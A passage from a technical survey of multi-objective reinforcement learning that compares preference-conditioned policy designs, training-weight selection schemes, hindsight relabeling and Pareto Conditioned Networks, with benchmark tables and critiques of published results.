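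Huang and colleagues conclude that combining the objectives early gives a wider range of behaviour, while combining them later gives more precise control because it disturbs the other objectives less. But a user who raises one weight to 0.95 is asking for some disturbance. Only 0.05 is left for the other four objectives, and a policy that follows the request should sacrifice them where necessary. Their nine-objective driving test is also an exception to the pattern. The advantage level had the highest expected utility there (0.634, against 0.608 for the reward level) but disturbed the other objectives slightly more.

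### Feeding the preference into the network

The simplest design is concatenation, which appends the preference weights to the state vector. In the first layer, these weights only shift each neuron's input by an amount that doesn't depend on the state, so later layers have to learn how the preference should change the response to the state. The preference can also easily end up with little influence on the output when the state has many more variables. In the D3PO tests, for example, the simulated humanoid has 348 state variables and only two preference weights.

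MOPPO's designers tried three alternatives:

- **Multiplied embeddings.** One layer processes the state and another processes the weights, and the network multiplies their outputs element by element. The preference can then strengthen or suppress individual features of the state.
- **A separate first layer for each objective.** The network averages the outputs of these layers using the user's weights, then passes the result to shared layers.
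- **A hypernetwork.** This is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. Here it reads the weights and generates the final layer of the actor and critic, while the earlier layers see only the state.

They tested the designs on the Minecart problem and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm with four targets, limited to three torques per joint. The table gives the hypervolume over five seeds:

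| Design | Minecart | Reacher (10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied embeddings | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 3.33 ± 0.17 |
| Separate first layers | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 2.64 ± 0.87 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 2.45 ± 0.91 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 104.7 ± 9.5 | 2.73 ± 0.60 |

Multiplied embeddings came last on Minecart and first on Reacher, so neither result is a good guide to how they would perform on a new problem. On Minecart, Envelope Q-learning had a lower hypervolume than the best MOPPO design but a higher expected utility (0.34 against 0.27). MOPPO's designers attribute part of its hypervolume advantage to randomized policies, which cover the Pareto front more densely.

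None of these tests included plain concatenation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PCHC* that concatenation is often not enough for a humanoid, because the relation between a preference and the joint movements is too complex. Their design has five expert networks at evenly spaced positions between two objectives. A fixed formula based on the beta distribution turns the user's weights into each expert's share of the output.

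This design had a higher hypervolume than one in which a network learned the shares (313.78 against 306.02 for getting up after a fall, and 0.20 against 0.14 for walking), but Li and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. They also did not test concatenation, which D3PO seems to use successfully. Going from two objectives to three adds 193 parameters to D3PO's networks for the ant, exactly the number needed for one more input to the actor and critic (64 parameters each) and one more critic output (65).

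Hyper-MORL, the method that *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* introduces, uses a hypernetwork to generate the whole policy. If the policy has $n$ parameters, the hypernetwork computes them as

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = M f(\mathbf{w}) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $f$ is a small network that turns the weights into ten numbers, $M$ is an $n \times 10$ matrix, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector of $n$ numbers. Every policy is therefore $\mathbf{b}$ plus a combination of the same ten directions. For the two-legged walker, $n$ is 11,150, so $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ together take as much storage as 11 separate policies.

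Training starts with $M$ at zero, so every weight vector gives the same policy $\mathbf{b}$. The first 15% of the steps improve that policy for equal weights. Each later update draws several weight vectors, runs the policy generated for each, and adjusts the hypernetwork with the PPO gradients. The equal-weight warm-up raised hypervolume by more than 40% on the swimmer and humanoid tasks, but raised or lowered it by less than 10% on the others.

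Some tasks may need fewer than ten directions. On the ant task, Hyper-MORL with only one direction, which confines all its policies to a straight line in parameter space, still beat a method that stores many separate policies.

### When the network ignores the preference

The PPO update does not force the actor to use the preference weights $\mathbf{w}$. Early in training, the objectives often agree because a robot that falls over does badly on all of them, so the actor can learn to stay upright without using the weights. If its actions have become nearly deterministic by the time the objectives start to conflict, the agent rarely tries the alternatives that other weights would favour, and the policy makes the same compromise for every $\mathbf{w}$.

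One remedy is to keep the policy random for longer. On Minecart, all 12 hyperparameter settings that MOPPO's designers tried led to collapse when the bonus for entropy had a weight of 0.001, while a weight of 0.01 worked well. To avoid this sensitivity, they set a target for entropy that starts high and falls during training, and adjust the bonus automatically to meet it. All three schedules they tried performed about equally well. Hyper-MORL resets the standard deviation of the actions to one after its warm-up, also to restore exploration. (CAPQL's entropy bonus has another purpose, which is to make the best policy unique.)

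Randomness keeps the alternatives available but doesn't require the policy to respond to the weights. D3PO adds a penalty for this. At each update, the program changes $\mathbf{w}$ slightly to get a nearby $\mathbf{w}'$, and compares the two action distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when they are identical:

$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_1\Big)^2$$

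The second term is a target proportional to the distance between the weight vectors. With $\alpha = 1$, the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45) are 0.1 apart, so the target divergence is 0.1. A policy that ignores the weight vector has zero divergence and incurs a penalty.

Without the penalty, hypervolume on the humanoid fell from 3.76 to 2.32 (in units of 10⁵), and the policy collapsed to a single trade-off. The effect was smaller on the hopper (1.30 to 1.22) and the ant (1.91 to 1.86). With $\alpha = 0$, the penalty rewards identical behaviour, and the humanoid policy collapsed again. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 1 made almost no difference.

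The penalty pushes behaviour to change as the preference weights change, but it does not determine the direction, which PPO still has to find. It also pushes for change where none may be needed, since one policy can be best for a whole range of weights. The paper expects PPO to override the penalty in such cases. A smoothly varying policy also cannot meet the divergence target at every distance between weight vectors, because halving a small distance halves the target but cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

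The paper also claims that several older methods had collapsed on the humanoid, citing their score of zero for sparsity, a measure of the gaps between solutions. This is weak evidence because the table rounds their scores to two decimals, and D3PO's own score of 0.003 would also round to zero.

### One network or many specialists

A conditioned policy may do worse at a particular weighting than a policy trained only for that weighting, as it did in one of Castelletti and colleagues' reservoir tests. Li and colleagues checked for this on their humanoid by training separate policies for fixed weights. They describe the conditioned policy's performance as comparable, based on a plot without numerical values. Each policy trained for 12,000 iterations, and each fixed-weight policy used all of them on one weighting.

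The conditioned policy also covered a wide range of trade-offs. In the fall-recovery task, the simulated robot had to get up and then withstand strong pushes. The last row shows an existing method with a fixed reward:

| Weight on saving energy | Energy used (joules) | Stayed standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 463 | 62.2% |
| 0.75 | 481 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 518 | 75.7% |
| 0.25 | 583 | 92.0% |
| 0 | 666 | 96.6% |
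| Fixed reward | 550 | 69.2% |

At equal weights, the conditioned policy used less energy than the fixed-reward policy and stayed standing more often. Li and colleagues also ran it on a physical Unitree G1 robot. With all the weight on saving energy, the robot got up with less effort but lost its balance when pushed. It withstood the same pushes when all the weight was on stability.

Comparisons between preference-conditioned policies and sets of specialist policies depend on how much experience each method gets. The Hyper-MORL paper compares its method with PG-MORL, which trains a population of separate policies, on seven robot tasks. Both methods used the same policy network, PPO algorithm and number of steps, which ranged from 12 million to 120 million depending on the task. Hyper-MORL had the higher mean hypervolume on five tasks. PG-MORL did better on HalfCheetah (5.75 against 5.53,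 in units of 10⁶) and the humanoid (4.69 against 4.32, in units of 10⁷).

The D3PO paper makes a similar comparison with C-MORL, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. C-MORL first trains several policies in parallel at fixed weights. It then fills gaps in the front by improving one objective while requiring the others to stay above set levels. Both methods had 5 million steps, the same size of network and five seeds:

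| Task | Hypervolume, D3PO | Hypervolume, C-MORL | Parameters, D3PO | Parameters, C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives (10⁵) | 1.35 ± 0.08 | 1.18 ± 0.05 | 10,632 | 1,361,052 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives (10⁷) | 2.20 ± 0.05 | 1.62 ± 0.13 | 10,825 | 2,062,200 |
| Ant, 2 objectives (10⁵) | 2.88 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 23,314 | 3,770,852 |
| Ant, 3 objectives (10⁷) | 3.65 ± 0.35 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 23,507 | 735,776 |
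| Humanoid, 2 objectives (10⁵) | 4.03 ± 0.05 | 2.08 ± 0.09 | 55,588 | 1,326,408 |
| Building heating, 9 objectives (10³¹) | 7.77 ± 0.11 | 6.38 ± 0.08 | 16,887 | 3,043,000 |

D3PO did better on every task, and by a wide margin on the ant task. The 22% difference in hypervolume on the heating task makes the improvement look larger than it is, because hypervolume multiplies small gains across nine objectives. A gain of about 2% on each objective would produce that difference, and expected utility also differs by about 2%.

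This is strong evidence for a conditioned policy when experience is scarce, but weaker evidence when it is plentiful. According to the D3PO paper, C-MORL's original experiments ran six to eight processes in parallel and gave each the full budget, so they used six to eight times as many steps as stated. The new comparison removed that advantage, but five million steps is a small budget for a method that may train up to 200 policies. PG-MORL's results suggest that specialists become more competitive with more experience. D3PO's designers also ran both methods in the comparison.

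The storage saving is proportionally large but hardly matters for networks this small, since C-MORL's largest set of policies takes up 14.4 megabytes. The saving would matter more with larger networks or on hardware with very little memory.

A conditioned policy can also respond to weights between those of any stored specialists. On the heating task, D3PO produced more than 2,000 distinct Pareto-optimal solutions with a single network. Li and colleagues switched their humanoid from one extreme preference to the other mid-task, and it adapted without falling. But a policy that accepts any weights does not necessarily change its behaviour smoothly as they vary. On HalfCheetah, Hyper-MORL produced nearly the same trade-off for many different weights, but clearly different trade-offs for two similar weights. Its designers attribute this to flat and concave parts of the front.

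## Choosing training weights and reusing experience

A conditioned policy can perform poorly on weight vectors that are rarely used in training, so the designer has to decide which ones to train on. Some methods also reuse each recorded step under several weight vectors.

### Random weights and their gaps

The simplest scheme draws a weight vector uniformly from the simplex (the set of all weight vectors) at the start of each episode. With many objectives, these draws rarely put most of the weight on one objective. For $d$ objectives and any threshold $c$ of at least 0.5, the probability that one of the weights exceeds $c$ is

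$$P\big(\max_i w_i > c\big) = d\,(1-c)^{d-1}$$

| Objectives | One weight above 0.5 | One weight above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 12% |
| 6 | 19% | 0.19% |
| 9 | 3.5% | 0.0023% |

With six objectives, only about ten of 5,000 episodes would put a weight above 0.8 on a single objective. A common shortcut, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each objective and dividing by the total, makes such weights even rarer. With three objectives, it lowers the 12% in the table to about 3%.

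Uniform sampling also has zero probability of giving an objective a weight of exactly zero. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a method for training image generators on several rewards, therefore sometimes draws a corner of the simplex, where one objective has all the weight, or a point on an edge, where only two objectives have any.

*PROMO* (2026), which trains four-legged robots, gives each of its three objectives a weight of at least 0.1. With no weight on following commands, the robot may get no signal from which to learn to walk. This minimum excludes 51% of the weight simplex, and the policy never trains with a weight above 0.8.

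An evenly spaced grid also has gaps if relative differences between weights matter. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) treats one weight vector as a good substitute for another if each weight is off by at most 0.0125 plus 40% of the target weight. The allowed error is therefore 0.21 for a target weight of 0.5 but only 0.017 for a target of 0.01. With 48 weight vectors for three objectives, both an even grid and random draws left parts of the simplex uncovered.

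The best distribution of training weights depends on the objectives. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models with weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which can concentrate draws near the centre of the simplex or near its edges. Draws near the centre worked well for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but they made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Draws near the edges restored it.

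### Optimistic Linear Support

The program can also use the solutions it has already found to decide which weight to train on next. Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) chooses the weight with the largest possible improvement. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined OLS with deep Q-learning, training a separate network for each chosen weight.

Suppose that training at $w = 1$ finds (10, 0) and training at $w = 0$ finds (0, 10). As $w$ varies, the weighted sum of each solution follows a straight line, and the two lines cross at $w = 0.5$:

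| Weight $w$ | Value of (10, 0) | Value of (0, 10) | Best known value | Upper bound | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The optimal value at each $w$ is the highest of many straight lines, so it is a convex function of $w$. Between two weights that the program has already solved, the line joining their optimal values is therefore an upper bound. Both values are 10 here, so the bound is 10 everywhere between them.

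The largest actual improvement is always at a corner weight, which is either an end of the range or a weight where the best known solution changes. Between two neighboring corners, the best known value is linear in the weight and the optimal value is convex, so the gap between them is convex and is largest at one of the corners.

OLS next trains at 0.5. If it finds (7, 7), the new corners are 0.3 and 0.7, each with a possible improvement of 1.2. If it then trains at 0.7 and finds (9, 4), the new corners are 0.6 and 0.8, with possible improvements of only 0.25 and 0.33, so it trains at 0.3 next. OLS stops when no corner has a possible improvement above a chosen threshold.

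The bound is valid only if the earlier runs found the best policies for their weights. A planning algorithm can determine how far its solution is from the optimum, but deep Q-learning can't, so Mossalam and colleagues use the bound as a heuristic. A single bad run can end the search early. If training at 0.5 had returned (10, 0) again, OLS would have marked that corner as solved and stopped, missing a solution that is better than both extremes for every weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

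To save training time, Mossalam and colleagues start each run from the network trained at the nearest weight. Resetting its last layer worked better than keeping the whole network, which could leave training stuck in a local optimum.

OLS also has to find every intersection of the value lines, which become hyperplanes with more objectives. Yang and colleagues considered this intractable for more than three objectives and left OLS out of their fruit-tree and *Super Mario Bros.* comparisons. OLS is still used with fewer objectives. For example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses it to choose weights for multi-objective PPO.

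### Generalized policy improvement

An upper bound can be far above what is attainable. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, instead rank corner weights by an improvement that the agent can already guarantee. They use generalized policy improvement (GPI), which combines a set $\Pi$ of learned policies into a new one:

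$$\pi^{\mathrm{GPI}}(s; \mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s, a)$$

In each state, the agent looks up the value of every action under every stored policy, applies the current weights, and takes the action with the highest weighted value. If the stored values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better because it can switch between policies during an episode.

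Suppose the agent first chooses between rewards of (6, 0) and (0, 4), then between (4, 0) and (0, 6). A policy trained on the first objective earns (10, 0), and one trained on the second earns (0, 10). At equal weights, each is worth 5. GPI evaluates the first choice as follows:

| First reward | Then follow the first policy | Then follow the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (10, 0), worth 5 | (6, 6), worth 6 |
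| (0, 4) | (4, 4), worth 4 | (0, 10), worth 5 |

The agent takes (6, 0) and then (0, 6), for a total of (6, 6), without training at equal weights. The guaranteed improvement at $w = 0.5$ is therefore 1, the most any policy could gain there. OLS would have estimated the possible improvement at 5.

GPI linear support (GPI-LS) trains next at the corner weight with the largest guaranteed improvement. That improvement can be zero even where a better policy exists, for instance if the better policy passes through states where the stored policies perform badly. GPI-LS therefore keeps each corner on its list until training there has finished. Alegre and colleagues prove that it finds a complete CCS in a finite number of rounds if every finished run produces an optimal policy. If each run's policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the final set is within $\epsilon$ of optimal at every weight vector.

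In larger problems, a single conditioned network replaces the set of policies. While acting, the agent compares its estimates for all the weight vectors it has trained on, as the envelope update does when learning. An extended version, GPI-PD, also learns a model of the environment to generate simulated steps. It concentrates on the states where the current estimate appears, based on GPI, to be furthest off.

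Alegre and colleagues measured each method's largest loss, over all weight vectors, relative to the best possible policy. On Deep Sea Treasure, with 4,000 steps per round, GPI-LS quickly brought this loss close to zero. SFOLS, which chooses weights with OLS, did not, because its short runs often produced suboptimal policies that then distorted its choice of weights. Results for Envelope Q-learning, which trained on random weights, varied widely between runs.

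The results on Minecart were similar. SFOLS is the more informative comparison for weight selection, because envelope Q-learning also has a different update rule. On a one-legged hopper with continuous actions, both GPI methods had a higher expected utility than PG-MORL, even though PG-MORL's six agents together had ten times as much experience.

### Training on the weights with the lowest reward

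Lee and colleagues adapt the whole distribution of weights. Their method, MAESTRO, starts with uniform sampling. Before each update of the language model, it draws a batch of weight vectors and measures the weighted reward that the model earns under each. It then shifts the distribution towards weights with below-average rewards. Training aims for the best result under the least favourable distribution in an allowed set $\mathcal{P}$:

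$$\max_\theta \; \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, \mathbf{w})}\right]$$

Lee and colleagues report the best Pareto front on most of their tasks, which had two or three objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as the fastest alternative.

However, a policy can earn a low reward at some weights even when it has nothing left to learn there. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are the only solutions, a perfect policy earns 5 at equal weights and 10 at either extreme. MAESTRO would train more at equal weights, where no improvement is possible, although limits on the Dirichlet parameters keep it from training only there. Choosing weights by the gap between the policy's reward and the best attainable reward would avoid the problem, but the best attainable reward is usually unknown.

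### Rescoring stored experience

Off-policy methods can learn from steps that a different policy collected, and they can relabel those steps with new weights because each step is stored with its full reward vector. Envelope Q-learning relabels at random, drawing the new weights regardless of what happened in the episode, so a run of failed episodes doesn't change the range of weights used in training.

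The weighting an agent follows while collecting experience affects which states and actions are in the buffer, and relabeling can't change those. Abels and colleagues point out that experience collected by the best policy for one weighting can harm training for another. In addition to the usual buffer of recent steps, they keep a second buffer of whole episodes whose return vectors differ widely. When it is full, they discard the episodes that add least to this variety. They store whole episodes because a missing step can prevent information about a late reward from reaching earlier states. This method, called diverse experience replay, improved all the methods they tested.

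Hindsight relabeling instead chooses the weights that seem to fit what the episode achieved. An episode with a return of (3, 1) might get the weights (0.75, 0.25). The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a method for agents that pursue goals. If a robot arm aims for one point and reaches another, the program relabels the attempt as if the second point had been the goal, so the arm's controller can train on it as a success.

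The analogy is weaker for weights. Reaching a point is a success by definition if that point is the goal, and an episode can also achieve a target return, but it can't achieve a weight vector. A return of (3, 1) may be a poor result for weights (0.75, 0.25), since it is worth 2.5 under those weights, while a policy that earns (10, 0) would get 7.5. The relabeled steps are still valid data because the critic can estimate the value of any action under any weights. But hindsight relabeling makes the training weights depend on the agent's behaviour, so an agent with a narrow range of behaviour may train on a narrow range of weights.

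### When hindsight relabeling helps or harms

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added relabeled copies of stored transitions to CAPQL's buffer, some with weights sampled near the requested ones and others with weights based on the whole episode's return. They tested six simulated robots with two objectives each, using 300,000 steps and five random seeds. Expected utility rose on four of the six robots and hypervolume on five.

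Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four algorithms, including CAPQL and GPI-PD, on nine continuous-control tasks with two or three objectives. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, and most comparisons used 16 seeds. Relabeling with the achieved trade-off reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 algorithm-task combinations, raised it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16.

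They call the problem preference coverage collapse. A hopper that falls within a few dozen steps may have only shuffled forward briefly. Relabeling replaces the requested weights for the whole episode with weights that match this shuffle. After many such episodes, the critic has trained on a narrow range of weights, and the policy does badly elsewhere. In the 19 harmed combinations, the relabeling agent achieved less than 90% of the ordinary agent's utility at an average of 69% of weight vectors.

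Short episodes made the harm worse. On the two-objective hopper, ignoring episodes of fewer than 200 steps recovered 61% of the loss. But short episodes can't be the whole cause, because the swimmer and HalfCheetah tasks never end early and GPI-PD had its largest losses there. Inaccurate labels are an unlikely cause, because the critic's errors were smaller on relabeled steps than on the originals in 34 of the 36 combinations. This suggests that the critic had learned the narrow range well.

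Both groups tested CAPQL on the same six robots. The table gives the effect on expected utility in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The values for Hindsight Preference Replay are calculated from its published means and standard deviations:

| Robot | CAPQL | With Hindsight Preference Replay | Effect of Hindsight Preference Replay | Effect in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 ± 635 | 2,943 ± 144 | 1.24 | −3.48 |
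| Walker | 1,056 ± 273 | 1,321 ± 208 | 1.09 | −2.16 |
| Ant | 1,823 ± 191 | 2,061 ± 157 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | 323 ± 125 | 1,613 ± 464 | 3.79 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,617 ± 202 | 1,603 ± 320 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 ± 1.7 | 22.1 ± 1.9 | −0.06 | −0.48 |

Hindsight Preference Replay probably avoided the collapse because it keeps a share of the requested weights in training. It keeps every original step, and relabeled copies make up 30% to 70% of each training batch. When Bonin and colleagues varied the share of relabeled steps on the hopper, the effect was 0.02 at 50%, −0.49 at 75% and −3.48 at 100%.

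Bonin and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, since they also describe storing the relabeled step alongside the original. That would leave half the labels unchanged even with full relabeling, and they found no harm when half the labels were changed. In the runs where relabeling did harm, the relabeled steps therefore presumably replaced the originals.

Many of the labels in Hindsight Preference Replay are also close to the requested weights. At equal weights and a medium setting, the neighbourhood draws typically differ from the requested weights by about 0.11. Bonin and colleagues tested a similar remedy that mixes three-quarters of the requested weights with one-quarter of the achieved weights. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations, but mostly by returning them to the level they reached without relabeling.

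These differences explain the lack of harm better than they explain the gains. When Bonin and colleagues relabeled with uniformly random weights, they found no clear effect on the hopper (−0.15) or the swimmer (0.12). Longer training may account for part of the humanoid's improvement, which appeared late in the 300,000 steps. Drawing weights from a neighbourhood may also help by extending training beyond the cone of central weights that CAPQL normally uses.

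Shianifar and colleagues do not report separate results for the two kinds of labels, so it is unknown how much hindsight contributes. It may contribute little when one objective is a penalty. Their formula turns a large negative return into a weight of almost zero, so a robot that moves forward and uses energy gets a label with nearly all the weight on speed.

Bonin and colleagues found the same flaw in the standard formula and corrected it before running their main tests. With the uncorrected formula, every label was uninformative for HalfCheetah and the swimmer, the two robots whose expected utility did not improve with Hindsight Preference Replay. But 95% of the walker's labels were also uninformative, and its expected utility did improve. Random relabeling is the safer default until someone tests the two kinds of labels separately.

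## Asking for a return instead of a weight: Pareto Conditioned Networks

Hindsight relabeling suits returns better than weights, because every episode is an example of how to get the return it ended with. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé use this in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (PCN). The user specifies a desired return vector and the number of steps in which to reach it (the horizon), rather than how much each objective matters. The network then predicts the action that led to that result in past episodes. The idea comes from single-objective work on reward-conditioned policies, also known as upside-down reinforcement learning, where the return is an input instead of a quantity to maximize.

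### Turning an episode into labeled examples

Suppose a submarine moves at random and happens to reach a treasure worth 10 in seven steps. For each step, the program records the state, the return still to come, the number of steps left and the action taken:

| State | Return still to come | Steps left | Action (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, −7) | 7 | Right |
| One cell to the right | (10, −6) | 6 | Right |
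| … | … | … | … |
| Just above the treasure | (10, −1) | 1 | Down |

This episode gives seven training examples. A slower dive that reaches the same treasure in nine steps gives nine more, which are also correct because they show how to get a return of (10, −9) in nine steps.

Training is then ordinary classification, with the state $s_t$, the steps left $h_t$ and the return still to come $\mathbf{R}_t$ as inputs and the recorded action $a_t$ as the right answer. The cross-entropy loss for one example is

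$$L = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \mathbf{R}_t)$$

If the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9, it is 0.11. The training targets are recorded actions, so they stay fixed as the network changes, unlike the bootstrap targets in envelope Q-learning.

When the agent acts, the program updates the request after every step. It subtracts the reward just received from the desired return $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ and one from the desired horizon $\hat{h}$, which never goes below 1:

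$$\hat{\mathbf{R}} \leftarrow \hat{\mathbf{R}} - \mathbf{r}_t, \qquad \hat{h} \leftarrow \max(\hat{h} - 1,\; 1)$$

A request for (10, −7) in 7 steps becomes (10, −6) in 6 steps after a reward of (0, −1). This matches the second row of the table, so the network receives an input it has trained on. The subtraction is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor below 1, the program would have to discount the reward or rescale the remainder, and the published rule does neither.

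### Asking for slightly more than before

A network trained on random dives can only imitate random dives. To improve, PCN repeatedly asks for a little more than it has already achieved:

1. The program picks a non-dominated return from its dataset at random, along with the horizon of that episode.
2. It picks one objective and raises the desired value by a random amount, at most the standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns.
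3. The agent acts on this request, choosing actions at random according to the network's probabilities.
4. The program stores the episode under the return that it actually achieved. After a set number of episodes, it retrains the network.

If the non-dominated returns so far are (1, −1), (2, −3) and (5, −7), the standard deviation for treasure is about 1.7, so (5, −7) might become a request for (6.2, −7). No route gives exactly that return, but the network should act much as it would for (5, −7), and a small deviation may take the submarine to a treasure worth 8 that is eight steps away. The new episode goes into the dataset with return (8, −8), which later requests can build on. After training, the agent always takes the most probable action, so its policy is deterministic.

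The dataset holds a limited number of episodes, and the program has to choose which to delete. Let $d_i$ be the distance from episode $i$'s return to the nearest non-dominated return in the dataset. The crowding distance measures how isolated a return is, by adding up the gaps between its neighbours on either side in each objective. The score of an episode is

$$\text{score}_i = \begin{cases} -d_i & \text{if its crowding distance is above } 0.2 \\ -2\,(d_i + c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

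where $c$ is a small constant. The program deletes the lowest scores first. An isolated non-dominated episode has the best possible score, 0, while a duplicate of it scores $-2c$. Some dominated episodes survive if they lie in a thinly covered region. Without them, an early dataset might contain only a few successful routes, and the agent would keep collecting near-copies of those.

Pruning brings back some of the instability that classification was meant to avoid. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that better episodes keep replacing older ones, so the network has to fit a changing dataset.

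### Why concave points become reachable

In the earlier example with A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10), A or C scores higher than B under every weighting. If the agent makes a single choice between the three, PCN's dataset pairs (10, 0) with A, (4, 4) with B and (0, 10) with C, and a network can fit all three examples perfectly. The loss never compares one return with another, so the network can learn B as long as it is in the dataset. Pruning keeps it there because neither A nor C dominates it.

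PCN can also select points on a flat face. If some route earned (5, 5) in every episode, the user could request it directly.

However, PCN learns only from the returns of single episodes, so its training data includes no average returns, such as that of the coin toss between A and C. A user who cares about the average return would have to toss the coin and then request (10, 0) or (0, 10).

### The 2022 experiments

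*Pareto Conditioned Networks* compares PCN with two methods that produce many policies. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each with a different weighting of the objectives' gradients. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution over policy parameters, and each draw from it gives a policy with its own trade-off. The paper leaves out weight-conditioned Q-networks because they assume linear preferences. But the Radial Algorithm has the same limitation, since a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients is the gradient of their weighted sum.

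In addition to hypervolume, they used the $\varepsilon$-indicator. For each point on the true front $\mathcal{F}$, it finds the closest solution in the learned set $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, and it reports the largest of these distances:

$$I_\varepsilon = \max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\mathbf{v}' \in \hat{\mathcal{F}}} \; \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}' \rVert_\infty$$

The distance $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single objective. One missing point is enough to give a bad score, so they also report a version that averages the distances. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs:

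| Problem | Measure | PCN | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 ± 19 | 17,385 ± 6,521 | 22,437 ± 49 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | $\varepsilon$-indicator | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.687 ± 0.222 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 ± 0.7 | 123.8 ± 23.0 | 123.9 ± 0.3 |
| Minecart | $\varepsilon$-indicator | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.596 ± 0.889 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
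| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 ± 6.3 | 429.1 ± 27.5 | 466.0 ± 31.2 |
| Crossroad | $\varepsilon$-indicator | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.660 ± 0.200 | 0.408 ± 0.039 |

On the concave map of Deep Sea Treasure, the Radial Algorithm found only the nearest and farthest treasures, yet it reached about 98% of PCN's hypervolume. The two algorithms differ clearly on the $\varepsilon$-indicator. PCN's averages are consistent with four runs finding all ten treasures and one run missing the treasure worth 74.

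The $\varepsilon$-indicator is also flawed. The paper describes it as showing how much worse the learned set can be, but its formula counts gains as well as losses. The Radial Algorithm's 0.667 comes from the treasure worth 24, which is 13 steps away. The closest solution the algorithm found was the treasure one step away, which saves the user 12 steps on a scale of 18. If the formula counted only losses, the Radial Algorithm would score about 0.28.

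Minecart shows the benefit where the Pareto front is flat. The cart holds 1.5 units of ore in total, so full loads that mix the two ores lie on a straight line. PCN found many mixtures along this line, whereas both baselines found only a few and used more fuel.

In Crossroad, the agent sees an image of a junction and controls its traffic lights, trading off the number of cars that get through against their waiting time. PCN's solutions dominated those of the other two methods almost everywhere. The exception was the policy of never switching the lights, which all three methods found.

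Walkroom is a grid environment for testing larger numbers of objectives, with one dimension per objective. Each step subtracts 1 from the objective for the dimension in which the agent moves. The exits lie along an uneven border, so each exit offers a different trade-off. The experiments ran each method 20 times on grids with two to nine objectives. The Radial Algorithm did poorly and required too much computation above five objectives, because the number of policies it needs grows exponentially. With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the $\varepsilon$-indicator, probably because PCN missed a few points. PCN was generally ahead on hypervolume and on the averaged indicator. Above four objectives, MONES fell well behind PCN.

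### When a high return was luck

Repeating a recorded sequence of actions gives the same return only if the environment is deterministic. Suppose a safe action always returns (4, 4), while a risky one returns (6, 6) a tenth of the time and (0, 0) otherwise. After a few dozen tries, the dataset will almost certainly contain a (6, 6). Because (6, 6) dominates (4, 4), the program treats the lucky episode as the front. Every recorded (6, 6) came from the risky action, so a user who requests (6, 6) will get (0.6, 0.6) on average, however much data the network trains on.

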